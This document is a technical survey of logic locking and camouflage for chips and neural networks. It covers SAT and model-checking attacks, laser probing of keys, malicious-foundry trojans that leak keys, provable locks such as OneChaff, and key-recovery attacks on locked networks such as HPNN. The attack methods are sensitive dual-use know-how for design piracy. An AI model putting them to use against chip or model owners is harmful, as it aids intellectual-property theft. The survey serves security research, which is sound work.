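Camouflage also resisted attack, though the evidence is less clear. Efe and colleagues gave the cell types in one small circuit false labels, so that the attacker had to work out what each type really did. Even when the attacker knew the designer's synthesis settings, simulation left 379 possible interpretations. Efe and colleagues then had agents rewrite the circuit under the true interpretation and eight others. The true one gave the most compact code, as El Massad and colleagues' reasoning about clumsy circuits would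 predict, but its lead was only about the size of the difference between repeated runs.

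## Do locks hold on manufactured chips?

Researchers have tested most attacks on computer models of circuits, usually assuming that the attacker can set and read every memory element. A company that sells a locked chip can block that access. But a real chip contains its key, and someone with the right microscope may be able to read it.

### Attacking through the pins

A small example shows what an attacker loses without the scan chain. The circuit has one input *a*, one key bit *k*, and one memory element *s*, which a reset sets to 0. At each clock tick it computes

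*y* = *s* AND *a*

next *s* = *a* XOR *k*.

With the scan chain, the attacker can read the next value of *s* after one tick and work out *k*. Without it, the attacker sees only *y*, which is 0 at the first tick whatever *a* and *k* are. But if *a* is 0 at the first tick and 1 at the second, *s* takes the value of *k* and the second output reveals it. The attacker therefore needs a distinguishing sequence of inputs instead of a single input.

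To find one, the attacker unrolls the circuit, making one copy for each clock tick and feeding each copy's memory values into the next. The unrolled circuit has no memory, so the attacker can build a miter from it. But the formula grows with every tick, and the attacker doesn't know how many ticks will be enough. A circuit with 21 memory elements can have about two million states, and the one that exposes a wrong key may take many ticks to reach from the reset state.

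El Massad and his co-authors had sketched this attack in 2015. El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara (2017), in *Reverse Engineering Camouflaged Sequential Circuits Without Scan Access*, tested a version that uses a model checker, a program that determines whether a system with memory can ever reach a state of a given kind. It looks for distinguishing sequences up to a set length. When it finds no more, a longer sequence might still separate the remaining candidates, so the attacker runs up to three checks:

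1. Is there only one way left to fill in the camouflaged gates?
2. If not, do all the remaining ways give the same output and the same next state, from every state and for every input?
3. If not, can the model checker find a distinguishing sequence of any length?

The attack ends if the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, or if the answer to the third is no. Otherwise the attacker raises the length limit and continues. Answering the third question can take extremely long. El Massad and colleagues proved only that the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which is thought to include problems much harder than SAT.

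They camouflaged 32 gates at random in each of 16 benchmark circuits, ten times per circuit, and the attack succeeded in 135 of the 160 runs. The table shows five of the circuits.

| Circuit | Gates | Memory elements | Runs solved, out of 10 | Time per solved run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1196 | 529 | 18 | 10 | 13 to 40 minutes |
| s400 | 162 | 21 | 7 | 1.4 hours to 6 days |
| b14 | 5,678 | 245 | 10 | 4 to 9.5 hours |
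| s5378 | 2,779 | 179 | 1 | 22 minutes |
| s9234 | 5,597 | 228 | 0 | – |

With scan access, the 2015 attack had solved the circuits s5378, s9234 and the much larger s38584 in under 42 minutes each, with more gates camouflaged than in the runs without scan access. Without it, every run on s38584 crashed, and El Massad and colleagues left that circuit out of the 160.

A circuit's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to attack. The small circuit s400 has 21 memory elements but only three inputs and six outputs for controlling and observing them, and some attacks on it needed sequences of up to 90 inputs. On s1196, the attack still worked with 256 gates camouflaged, and no sequence was longer than ten inputs. Even the failed runs identified at least 30 of the 32 gates on s400 and a similar circuit, and between 21 and 29 on s5378. El Massad and colleagues call their evidence mixed, which seems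 right. Closing the scan chain can lengthen this attack from minutes to days, or stop it altogether, but a designer can't assume that it will.

*DFSSD*, by Roshanisefat, Kamali and colleagues, presents a lock designed to exploit the attack's weak points. The lock duplicates some of the circuit's states, and a key bit selects between the copies. Both values of the bit are correct but lead to different next states, so neither of the first two checks succeeds. The lock also adds a counter, and a wrong key causes an error only when the counter and the circuit's state together match a particular pattern. With a 32-bit counter, the model checker may have to search more than four billion ticks ahead. A chip running at a billion ticks a second reaches that point in about four seconds, so the delay mainly slows the solver. But the secret pattern is built into the gates that cause the error, as in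 TTLock, so the lock may be open to the same kind of structural attack.

Researchers have tested locks like this less than locks on memoryless logic. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (Tan, Karri and colleagues, 2020) reports on a contest in which 18 teams registered to attack locked circuits over about three months. A lock that added extra states to a circuit survived, but most teams had worked only on locks for memoryless logic.

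### Locking the scan chain

A designer who still wants to test the chip can lock the scan chain instead of closing it. Suppose the chain has three memory elements, with an XOR key gate between the first and the second. If the key bit is 1, the gate flips every bit shifted into the second or third element and every bit shifted out of the first. For the attacker, this is the same as a circuit with XOR key gates on some of its inputs and outputs.

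*ScanSAT* (2019) describes an attack that models the locked chain as an ordinary locked circuit in this way and runs the SAT attack on it. The attack also works when the logic has its own lock, provided the SAT attack can break that lock, so locking the scan chain doesn't make up for a weak lock on the logic.

Another defence changes the scan key at every clock tick, and *DynUnlock* (2020) presents an attack on that too. A pseudorandom number generator computes all the keys from a secret starting value, so the attacker still has a fixed string of bits to find. According to Roshanisefat and colleagues, an attack called shift-and-leak defeated a further design, meant to stop anyone from reading out the chip's internal state after the designer had loaded the key.

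### Reading the key from a working chip

A locked chip malfunctions whenever its key is missing, so every lock keeps its key in ordinary registers for as long as the chip is running, as Engels, Hoffmann and Paar (2022) point out in *A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking*. A chip that encrypts data, by contrast, can fetch its key from protected memory when it needs it and erase the working copy soon afterwards. Protected memory doesn't protect a lock's key once the key has been copied into the registers. Because the key never changes, an attacker can also spend as long as they need measuring it.

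In *The Key is Left under the Mat*, Rahman, Tajik and colleagues read every key bit of two locked circuits through the back of a programmable chip, without using the layout. The chip was made with a 28-nanometre process, and the circuits were a small test circuit with eight key bits and a benchmark with 596 gates and 32 key bits. The team used a type of laser microscope that laboratories use to find faults in chips. They estimated that an attacker could rent the equipment for about $300 an hour and would need at most eight working days, for less than $20,000 in total. Doubling the key length would only double the scanning time.

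An attacker without the layout learns the key bits but not necessarily their order. Someone who knows only that 64 of 128 key bits are 1 still has about 2^124 possible keys. A foundry doesn't have this problem, because the layout shows where each register's wire leads.

Tan and colleagues doubt that optical probing will work on the newest chips. The best optical tools can distinguish details about 200 nanometres apart, and on a 7-nanometre chip a spot that size covers many gates. A designer can also pack the key gates tightly among others, or use silicon that absorbs the light. These objections are reasonable, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that others have used such tools to read the contents of a 14-nanometre memory. Engels and colleagues also count electron beams and fine needles among a foundry's tools, which aren't subject to the limit on optical resolution.

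Test circuitry can make the problem worse. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Kiyan, Renkes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between how easy a chip is to test and how well it resists physical attack, because the scan chains used for testing also help someone with an optical probe extract sensitive data.

Locking research, including *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact*, generally assumes that shields will stop probing. Engels and colleagues reply that shields make probing harder but don't remove the underlying weakness.

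### A factory that changes the design

Locking research also mostly assumes that the foundry builds exactly the chip it was asked to build. Chhotaray and Shrimpton, in *Hardening Circuit-Design IP Against Reverse-Engineering Attacks*, call such a foundry "honest-but-curious". A fully malicious foundry could add a circuit that leaks the key once the designer unlocks the chip. Chhotaray and Shrimpton know of no remotely practical scheme that would be secure against this.

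In *TAAL*, Jain, Zhou and Guin (2019) worked out how small the addition could be. It does nothing until a rare combination of signals occurs, and then it sends key bits to the chip's outputs. The foundry needs one unlocked chip to use it. Since foundries commonly run the production tests, they can choose a trigger that the tests never set off. In a benchmark circuit with 2,416 gates, Jain and colleagues counted about 1.8 trillion suitable triggers, each using only four signals.

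Jain and colleagues simulated the attack on circuits with 128-bit keys but did not build a chip. The added circuitry increased the size of the largest circuit (78,076 gates) by about 0.13% and the smallest (2,064 gates) by up to 4.6%. A designer could try to detect the change by photographing the layers of some sample chips and comparing them with the layout. The attack works regardless of the lock, because it takes the key from the wires that deliver it. Others had proposed locking as a defence against malicious additions, arguing that a foundry can't plan a good trigger in a circuit it doesn't understand. Jain and colleagues avoid this problem by using only wires that the key doesn't affect.

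Engels and colleagues describe an even smaller change, made to the masks, that would bypass EPIC's encrypted key delivery. EPIC's inventors had considered such an attack unrealistic. Engels and colleagues did not carry it out, but they argue that it is now realistic because mask makers and foundries routinely repair defects in masks and could use the same equipment to permanently set a wire to 0 or 1. EPIC's protection ends in a yes-or-no check of a digital signature. A foundry that set the result to "yes", and had read the key from one working chip, could activate as many extra chips as it liked.

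### Is it enough to raise the cost?

Engels and colleagues conclude that current locks will probably never stop a determined malicious foundry, and that even a lock that resisted the SAT attack perfectly would fail. They also criticise attackers for not saying exactly what their attacks achieve. The SAT attack on EPIC lets a pirate obtain the design, but not activate extra chips made from the original masks.

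In 2020, Tan and colleagues replied to an earlier version of this critique. They argued that probing exploits how a lock is built rather than the lock itself, and that locking should protect a design during manufacture, while separate anti-tamper technology should protect it afterwards. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) accepts that optical probing directly threatens the key, but is still subtitled "A Recipe for Logic Locking to Prevail".

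This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't fully answer the critique. The foundry that made the chips can buy an unlocked one later, and the key inside usually fits every chip of that design. Against the foundry, then, the lock is no stronger than the anti-tamper protection on the chips customers receive.

Even so, Engels and colleagues accept that locking makes attacks harder. It will almost certainly stop a single rogue employee. It can also protect a secret military chip if the foundry is honest and a thief intercepts the layout but can never obtain a working copy. The thief would then have to rely on attacks that need only the netlist. Large foundries also risk their reputations and contracts if they cheat, though Engels and colleagues point out that many smaller foundries make prototypes and short production runs.

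Whether the extra cost deters anyone depends on what the design is worth. If Rahman and colleagues' $20,000 estimate applied to a commercial chip, it would deter a hobbyist but probably not a company that hoped to sell a hundred thousand copies.

### What locking costs and who uses it

Simple locks add little overhead to large chips. Adding 128 key gates to a million-gate design increases the gate count by about 0.01%. On small benchmark circuits, researchers often let the lock add 5% to the area. Jain and colleagues fitted 30 key bits into a 160-gate circuit within this limit. Stronger locks, such as the compound version of SARLock, can need far more area and power. The effect on speed depends on where the key gates go. Tan and colleagues complain that researchers test locks with different circuits, key lengths and time limits, so a designer can't easily tell how much security a given overhead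 provides.

A lock can also endanger the data a chip handles. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* reports tests of three types of lock on open-source encryption circuits. A wrong locking key can make such a circuit leak its secret encryption key through its outputs. One maliciously chosen locking key exposed over 70% of an encryption key, and an attacker who also controlled other inputs could get all of it.

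Some companies sell these techniques. El Massad and colleagues cite a library of camouflaged cells from SypherMedia, and Tan and colleagues cite a similar product from Rambus. Synopsys offers locking in TestMAX. The Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped fund the researchers in Tan and colleagues' contest. The contest's judges and observers included people from DARPA, the Army Research Laboratory, Boeing and IBM.

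None of this shows how many chips on sale are locked, or how well the locks work. Engels and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers lacked insight into what companies need to prevent piracy and what they do to prevent it. Companies have little reason to announce which of their chips are locked, and even less to announce that someone has broken a lock.

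## Which circuits can provably be hidden?

Chhotaray and Shrimpton had criticized earlier locks for lacking a formal definition of security. In 2022 they published one, along with a lock they proved secure under it. They also pointed out that some functions can't be hidden by any lock once a working chip is on sale.

### Two games

Chhotaray and Shrimpton describe a lock as a pair of algorithms, Hide and Restore. Hide takes the original circuit and produces a secret key and an "opaque" circuit for the foundry. Restore takes a finished chip and the key, and returns a chip that computes the original function *F*. They model fabrication as a separate algorithm because the foundry carries it out and might cheat, although their security proof assumes that it doesn't.

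They define security through two games. In both, a referee picks *F* at random from the functions that the foundry considers possible, runs Hide, and gives the attacker the opaque circuit. The attacker can also query a restored chip. The attacker wins the key-recovery game by finding any key that makes the chip compute *F*, and wins the function-recovery game by producing any circuit that computes *F* on every input. A lock is secure in a game if an attacker with limited time and queries has a tiny chance of winning.

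A lock that prevents function recovery also prevents key recovery, because an attacker with a working key can put it into the opaque circuit to get *F*. The reverse isn't true. In Chhotaray and Shrimpton's deliberately absurd counterexample, the opaque circuit is an encoding of the original, and the key is 128 random bits. The attacker can read off the whole function and still know nothing about the key. The chip must also reject every other key, because an attacker wins the key-recovery game by finding any key that works. The AES lock from 2016 came close to being a real example, because its key stayed secret but a removal attack recovered the original design.

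### Functions that queries give away

An attacker with a working chip can ignore the netlist and try to learn the function from the chip's outputs alone. A lock can't prevent this, because the chip has to produce correct outputs for customers.

The simplest case is a circuit with so few inputs that an attacker can query every combination. With ten inputs, 1,024 queries produce the whole truth table. Chhotaray and Shrimpton note that four of the circuits Subramanyan and colleagues used to test the SAT attack had ten inputs or fewer. Each appeared in 21 locked versions, so no lock could have protected 84 of the 441 test circuits. Excluding those 84 barely changes the attack's success rate. It broke 418 of the 441 circuits, or 95%, so it must have broken at least 334 of the other 357, or 94%.

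Functions with shallow decision trees are also easy for an attacker to learn, even if they have hundreds of inputs. A decision tree tests one input at a time, and each answer determines which input to test next. The tree is shallow if every path through it is short. For example, the function (*a* AND *b*) OR *c* needs at most three tests: first *c*, then *a*, then *b*. The method for learning these functions also works on a broader class, functions with only a few large Fourier coefficients.

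### Fourier coefficients

A parity is the XOR of some subset of the inputs. The parity of the empty subset is always 0. A Boolean function has one Fourier coefficient for each subset *S*, which measures how well the function matches that parity:

coefficient of *S* = (share of inputs on which *F* equals the parity of *S*) − (share on which it differs).

A coefficient of 1 means that the two always agree, −1 that they always disagree, and 0 that they agree half the time. The function (*a* AND *b*) OR *c* has eight coefficients.

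| Parity | Matching inputs, out of 8 | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 3 | −1/4 |
| *a* | 5 | 1/4 |
| *b* | 5 | 1/4 |
| *c* | 7 | 3/4 |
| *a* XOR *b* | 3 | −1/4 |
| *a* XOR *c* | 5 | 1/4 |
| *b* XOR *c* | 5 | 1/4 |
| *a* XOR *b* XOR *c* | 3 | −1/4 |

The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1, and together the coefficients determine the function. If 0 is written as +1 and 1 as −1, *F* is the sum of all the parities, each multiplied by its coefficient. The largest coefficient alone gives a good approximation here, since a circuit that outputs *c* is right on seven of the eight inputs and fails only on 110.

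The learner can easily estimate one coefficient by querying random inputs and counting the matches. But a function with 64 inputs has 2^64 coefficients, so the learner needs a way to find the large ones. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so at most 100 coefficients can have a size of 0.1 or more.

The Goldreich-Levin algorithm, also known as the Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm, finds them by elimination. It relies on being able to estimate the sum of the squares of a whole group of coefficients from a modest number of samples (*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, 2025).

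In the example, suppose the learner is searching for every coefficient of at least 0.6. It separates the parities that include *c* from those that don't. The squared coefficients in the group with *c* add up to 0.75, the share of inputs on which flipping *c* changes the output. The other group's total is only 0.25, less than the square of 0.6 (0.36), so the learner discards it. Splitting the first group by *a* leaves *c* and *b* XOR *c*, with a total of 0.625. Splitting by *b* then leaves *c* alone.

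Each input requires one round of splitting, and few groups survive each round. According to *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016), the number of queries grows roughly as *n* log *n* times a polynomial in 1/θ, where *n* is the number of inputs and θ is the smallest coefficient the learner must find. The learner then estimates each large coefficient by sampling and combines the estimates into an approximation of the function, as *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes. The approximation is good if the omitted coefficients are small in total.

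A decision tree with at most *d* tests on each path has at most 4^*d* nonzero coefficients, all of them multiples of 1/2^*d*. With at most five tests on each path, that is at most 1,024 coefficients, however many inputs the function has. The learner can round each estimate to the nearest multiple and recover the function exactly.

A random function is at the opposite extreme. Nearly all of its coefficients are nonzero, but with 64 inputs a typical one has a magnitude of only about one four-billionth, so no parity correlates noticeably with the function.

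For functions with a few large coefficients and many small ones, the learner gets only an approximation, which doesn't win the function-recovery game. The gap between approximation and exact recovery is widest for point functions, which are trivial to approximate but can take 2^*n* queries to recover. Calling a function unhideable therefore often means that an attacker can approximate it well, which would be enough for most pirates.

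### Unsuitable test circuits

In *Bad Benchmarks and a Fourier-Analytic Framework*, Chhotaray, Labowski and Shrimpton (2026) asked how many of the circuits that researchers use to test locks are unhideable in this sense. Learning from queries alone is often slow and inaccurate on circuits with many inputs, so they developed versions of the Fourier algorithms that use the original netlist, which anyone assessing a benchmark has.

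These versions rely on model counting, which finds how many inputs satisfy a formula, usually without trying each one. It works here because a coefficient depends only on how many inputs make the circuit differ from a parity. The algorithms can therefore check whether a circuit has the properties that would let an attacker learn it.

Chhotaray and colleagues found that most circuits in two standard test suites, ISCAS'85 and MCNC, are fundamentally unhideable. Newer benchmarks resisted the Fourier algorithms better, and the researchers recommend using those benchmarks more widely. But resistance to these algorithms doesn't prove that a circuit can be hidden, because another learning method might succeed.

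Many experiments on locks used ISCAS'85 circuits, including C432, C2670, C5315 and C7552. If an attacker can approximate such a circuit without seeing the netlist, a successful attack on it is weaker evidence against the lock. But the attacks usually recovered exact keys, and they also worked on circuits from later suites, such as S38584 and b14. The problem is more serious for a designer who reports that a lock on an ISCAS'85 circuit survived the SAT attack, because an attacker may be able to approximate the function without breaking the lock.

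An attacker without the original netlist would have to test for these properties from outside the circuit. Ghosh's *What's Behind the Oracle?* presents recent work on deciding whether a function has few nonzero coefficients using only queries.

### OneChaff

Chhotaray and Shrimpton's own lock, OneChaff, protects a memoryless circuit with one output bit. The designer chooses Δ inputs at random and flips the output for each. The foundry sees the altered function *H*, called the chaff, and an empty lookup table. The key lists the Δ inputs with their correct outputs, and the designer loads it into the table after manufacture. The finished chip uses the table for any input listed there and *H* for the rest. The design is based on SFLL-flex, which also stores its corrections in a table.

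Suppose the designer hides (*a* AND *b*) OR *c* by flipping its outputs for 011 and 100 to get *H*. The foundry can see *H* and knows that the real function differs from it on two inputs, which leaves 28 possible pairs. If the foundry also knows that the real function outputs 1 for exactly five inputs, as *H* does, then one flipped input must be among the five where *H* outputs 1 and the other among the three where it outputs 0. That leaves 15 pairs. A working chip gives the same output as *H* on 001, so querying it on that input rules out 001 as a flipped input and leaves 12 pairs.

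The security proof counts the remaining functions in the same way. It assumes that the foundry knows *h*, the number of inputs for which *F* outputs 1, and considers all functions with that *h* equally likely. After *q* queries, the attacker's chance of recovering *F* is at most

(Δ² / (2^*n* × (*h* − *q*)))^(Δ/4) + ε,

where ε is the share of these functions that an attacker can learn exactly from queries alone. The bound itself holds with probability at least 1 − 2/Δ². With 64 inputs, 1,024 flipped outputs and *h* = 2^62, the first term is less than 1 in 2^27,000.

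The theorem covers very few queries, though. It requires *q* to be less than both *h*/8 and Δ²/(256*n*), and in this example the second limit is 64. Covering a million queries would take at least 128,000 flipped outputs. The key has to store *n* bits for each flipped input, so it would grow from 65,536 bits to about 8.2 million, roughly a megabyte. The limit is probably much stricter than necessary, because a random query has about a 1 in 2^54 chance of hitting one of 1,024 flipped inputs. Even an attacker who made billions of random queries would be unlikely to find any.

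The table can also require a lot of hardware. Comparing an input with all 1,024 entries at once would take 65,536 XNOR gates, nearly 19 times the total number of gates in the C7552 benchmark.

### From the theorem to a real chip

OneChaff has the usual trade-off between errors and queries. In the 64-input example, the foundry has *H* from the start, and *H* is wrong on only 1,024 of 2^64 inputs. In *Reverse Engineer THIS! Towards Provable Cryptographic Protection for Circuit IP*, an essay for the security research company Galois, Shrimpton asks whether a designer would be happy if an attacker recovered an 80-input circuit's behaviour on all but one input. Under the theorem, that would still be a successful defence.

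The assumption that *F* is a random function may matter even more. Most functions with 40 inputs that output 1 about half the time would need more than ten billion gates, so nobody could design a chip to compute one. Real circuits compute much more regular functions, so a few flipped outputs may leave recognisable traces, as they did in the earlier locks that Han and colleagues broke. In the theorem, every function with the right number of 1s is equally plausible, so such traces don't help the attacker.

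Nobody has proved that ε is small for a realistic set of functions either. Chhotaray and Shrimpton conjecture that it is small when the set has little structure, but they know of no result that would prove it.

Shrimpton also notes that a designer would probably add the flips as a block of code that checks for the secret inputs, and that synthesis software might leave this block easy to find and remove, as it did with earlier locks. OneChaff doesn't yet extend to circuits with memory or several output bits. Shrimpton says the problem of hiding designs is "not even close" to solved.

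### Hiding everything except the size

*Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking* (Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2022) showed that several earlier definitions of security did not work. The definition published with SFLL required every attacker to have a low chance of success on every circuit. No lock can meet this requirement, because an attacker who always guesses the same circuit is certain to succeed when that circuit is the hidden one. A definition from 2020 was too weak, since a designer could meet it by giving the foundry the original circuit unchanged.

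Chhotaray and Shrimpton avoid the first problem by choosing the function at random. Beerel and colleagues accept their definition as sound but consider it too weak, because the attacker has to recover the whole function to win. Suppose a circuit consists of two independent halves and a lock hides only one. The lock can meet the definition, but if the rest of the chip never uses the hidden half, the attacker already has every part of the circuit that the chip uses.

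Their own definition resembles the standard definitions for encryption. An attacker knows two circuits of the same size and sees the locked netlist of one of them, chosen at random. The lock is secure if, for any such pair, the attacker can't identify the locked circuit noticeably better than by guessing. The attacker doesn't get a working chip, since a single well-chosen query would reveal which circuit was locked. Even so, Beerel and colleagues prove that if a lock meets this definition, an attacker with both the netlist and a working chip learns essentially nothing beyond what the chip's answers and the circuit's size reveal.

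A universal circuit meets this definition. It can act as any circuit up to a given size, depending on its key. A lookup table can act as any single gate with a given number of inputs, and a universal circuit also makes the connections between gates programmable. The designer gives the foundry the universal circuit and keeps the description of the real one secret as the key. The netlist is the same whichever circuit the designer chose, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't determine the choice from it.

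For a circuit with *n* gates, both the universal circuit and the key grow in proportion to *n* log *n*. A circuit with about a million gates would need a key of at least 21 million bits, or 2.6 megabytes. Beerel and colleagues also prove that a lock with a key even slightly shorter than *n* log *n* bits can meet their definition only if one-way functions exist. There are at least *n*^*n* circuits with *n* gates, and a shorter key has too few possible values to select among them all, so the locked netlist rules some of them out. Only the difficulty of the computation can then keep an attacker from finding out which. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. None of the locks that Beerel and colleagues reviewed relied on such an assumption, so they doubt that any with short keys meets the definition.

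This proof doesn't automatically cover the embedded FPGAs that some designers use for locking, because an FPGA's wiring is less flexible than a universal circuit's. A universal circuit's netlist reveals only the size of the hidden circuit, but attackers can query the chips once they are on sale, so security then depends on how hard the function is to learn from queries.

### When the wiring is visible

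Hiding the gates but leaving the wiring visible would add much less overhead. Beerel and colleagues' definition permits this if the designer declares that the lock may reveal the wiring. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wiring reveals in *Function Recovery Attacks in Gate-Hiding Garbled Circuits using SAT Solving*.

They studied garbled circuits, a cryptographic protocol that lets one person run another's circuit on a private input without seeing the values inside. The gate-hiding version also conceals what each gate does, so any gate could compute any of the 16 functions of two bits. The person running the circuit can see how the gates are connected, choose inputs and observe the outputs. This is like attacking a chip in which every gate is camouflaged, whereas El Massad and colleagues attacked large circuits with fewer than 10% of the gates hidden.

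The wiring helps because it limits what the circuit can compute. There are 2^65,536 Boolean functions with 16 inputs and one output, but 15 gates in a fixed arrangement can compute at most 16^15, or 2^60, of them. Yin and colleagues adapted the SAT attack to search among the possible gate types.

They also removed many duplicates from the search. If a gate's output is inverted, the gates that receive it can usually undo the inversion, so the attacker needs to consider only eight of the 16 types. If both of a gate's inputs come from gates that feed nothing else, three types (AND, NAND and XOR) are enough. For example, an OR gate there can become a NAND gate if the two gates before it invert their outputs. If only one input comes from such a gate, six types are enough. In an eight-gate example, these rules cut the number of combinations from about 4.3 billion to 150 million without excluding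 any function the circuit could compute.

Yin and colleagues also split the solver's task into smaller steps. The table compares their attack with a direct adaptation of El Massad and colleagues' method on three benchmark circuits.

| Circuit | Inputs | Hidden gates | Direct method | Improved attack | Queries in improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s349 | 24 | 112 | 2.3 hours | 4.2 minutes | 48 |
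| s386 | 13 | 188 | 4.4 hours | 9.1 minutes | 197 |
| s444 | 24 | 171 | 3.4 hours | 20 minutes | 66 |

A circuit with 24 inputs has nearly 17 million possible input combinations, so 48 queries cover only a tiny share of them. Across the main benchmarks it solved, the attack needed between 4 and 586 queries, with a median of 20. The number of inputs did not predict difficulty well, but circuits with more gates per output generally needed more queries and more time.

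Point functions still took many queries to recover. Yin and colleagues ran the attack on all 256 point functions with eight input bits, without using the fact that they were point functions. It recovered every one, but needed a median of 131 queries and as many as 252, close to the 256 needed to try every input. The wiring can rule out many functions, but it doesn't show which input gives the unusual output.

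The main benchmark circuits had at most 768 gates, fewer than many circuits in real use, and the attack ran out of memory or exceeded its 24-hour limit on some of the larger ones. Yin and colleagues report only the circuits they recovered, so their results don't give a success rate. They suggest adding redundant gates or structures like point functions to make the attack harder. Removing the leak itself requires hiding the wiring too, which brings back the overhead of a universal circuit.

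## Do key-locked neural networks hold up better than key-locked circuits?

A company that lets customers run its neural network on their own machines has to hand over the weights, much as a chip designer hands over a layout. Anyone who copies the weights has the whole product. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to prevent this theft by locking the weights so that they work properly only on hardware that holds a key.

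### Flipping a neuron's sign

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total, *z*. One common function, ReLU, outputs *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Each layer of neurons passes its outputs to the next, and the last layer gives the network's answer.

*Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) introduced the hardware-protected neural network, or HPNN. The owner picks some neurons and gives each one a key bit. If the bit is 1, the hardware flips the sign of *z*, the neuron's value before the activation function. The owner chooses the key before training, so training fits the weights to that key. The accelerator, the chip that does the network's arithmetic, stores the key in tamper-resistant memory. The designers tested HPNN against an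 attacker who retrains the stolen network.

Other locks change the weights themselves. *Deep-Lock* (2020) derives many keys from one master key on the device and uses them to lock the weights. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the owner alters a few especially sensitive weights, and the key is a list of their original values.

### Reading the key with a nudge

*Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) broke HPNN with a method much like the 2012 attack on EPIC. Suppose a locked neuron computes *z* = *x* − 2. At *x* = 2, *z* is 0 whatever the key is. Raising *x* slightly changes the neuron's output only if the key bit is 0, and lowering it slightly changes the output only if the bit is 1. So the attacker can find the bit by querying a working device at *x* = 2 and on either side, and seeing which change in *x* changes the answer.

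In a real network, the nudge must change *z* for one neuron without changing it for the others in its layer. The point where *z* is 0 depends only on the weights and on key bits in earlier layers, so the attacker can work through the network one layer at a time. But in a layer with more neurons than the layers before it, a suitable nudge may not exist. Li and colleagues used gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, for the key bits this leaves undecided.

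### Why gradient descent replaces the solver

The SAT attack doesn't work well on key-locked neural networks. Li and colleagues point out that a ReLU network translates into linear equations with some whole-number variables rather than a Boolean formula, and that solving these equations for a whole network isn't feasible. An attacker could instead write out the network's arithmetic as a digital circuit, but that circuit would consist largely of multipliers, which slowed the SAT attack even on small circuits.

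However, a network's output changes smoothly with most of its numbers, unlike a circuit's. The attacker replaces each sign, +1 or −1, with an adjustable number in between and runs the same inputs through the locked network and a working device. The attacker then uses calculus to find which way to adjust each number, for all key bits at once, to bring the two outputs closer. After many small adjustments, the attacker rounds each number to +1 or −1. Plaza and Markov's hill climbing on circuits was similar but tried one key bit at a time.

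Rounding can leave errors, so Li and colleagues check each layer before moving on. If the key is right so far, the real network's output should bend exactly where the attacker's copy predicts. If it doesn't, they flip the least certain key bits until it does. The table shows the longest key they tried on each network. The first two networks recognise handwritten digits and the other two sort small photographs.

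| Network | Key bits | Accuracy with correct key | Accuracy with wrong keys | Key bits found by gradient descent alone | Time for full attack | Queries in full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 87.6% | 0.35 seconds | 444 |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 85.9% | 10 seconds | 1,464 |
| ResNet | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 56.6% | 21 minutes | 122,744 |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 54.6% | 1.9 hours | 95,808 |

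The full attack found every key bit in all 12 tests. On the two larger networks, though, a thief would hardly need the attack, because a random wrong key lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. SARLock's wrong keys are nearly harmless by design, but these are nearly harmless because a large network has so many neurons that flipping a couple of hundred signs has little effect.

### Almost right is good enough

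Attacks like AppSAT, which find an approximate key, matter most for locked networks. A circuit that gets 1% of its additions wrong is useless for most purposes, but a network that is right 94% of the time instead of 95% is worth nearly as much to a thief, who can also retrain it a little to make up the difference.

Someone who steals a locked image classifier may not need a working device to recover the key, because they can measure the classifier's accuracy with labelled images. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (Basak, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on a lock that swaps neighbouring columns of weights in three layers. Each layer has a 256-bit key, which gives 2^768 combinations. The attackers tried both values of each bit and kept the one that gave higher accuracy on 5,000 labelled images. In about seven minutes, they recovered 85% of the bits and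 raised accuracy from 58% to 93%, compared with 96% for the original.

All three layers used the same key, so the experiment effectively tested a 256-bit lock. The paper also reports that a new network trained on the same 5,000 images reached only 59% accuracy. That is a weak baseline, since ordinary classifiers usually pass 90% with that many images of digits. The attack on the lock works, but an attacker would have had little reason to steal this network.

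### LLA

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) then designed *LLA*, a lock for language models. Hai Zhou, who had earlier studied the trade-off between errors and queries in circuits, worked on both the attack and the new lock. LLA protects a single place in a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with a feed-forward module. The module takes the list of numbers that represents a word, expands it with one weight matrix, applies a function like ReLU, and shrinks it with a second matrix. LLA shuffles some of the numbers in the expanded list before they reach the second matrix.

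1. The owner finds the block where outliers, which are abnormally large values, first appear. This was the first block in one of the test models and the second block in the other three.
2. The owner ranks the neurons in that block by how much they contribute to the outliers and picks the top ones, between 256 and 8,192 in the tests.
3. A fixed rotation mixes the chosen neurons' values, so that each outlier spreads over all of them.
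4. The owner divides the neurons into groups of 16 and secretly reorders the matching rows of the second matrix within each group. Only hardware with the key puts the values in the same order.

Outliers matter because large models tolerate most other damage. According to research that Li and colleagues cite, suppressing six top outliers in one Llama model did more harm than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights.

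The rotation is there because a few outliers would be easy to put back. Without it, some random keys left the most important neurons in place, and the model still worked fairly well. The rotation might turn four values such as 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, −4, −4, 4. If a wrong key then swaps the first two, undoing the rotation gives 0 where the 8 should be.

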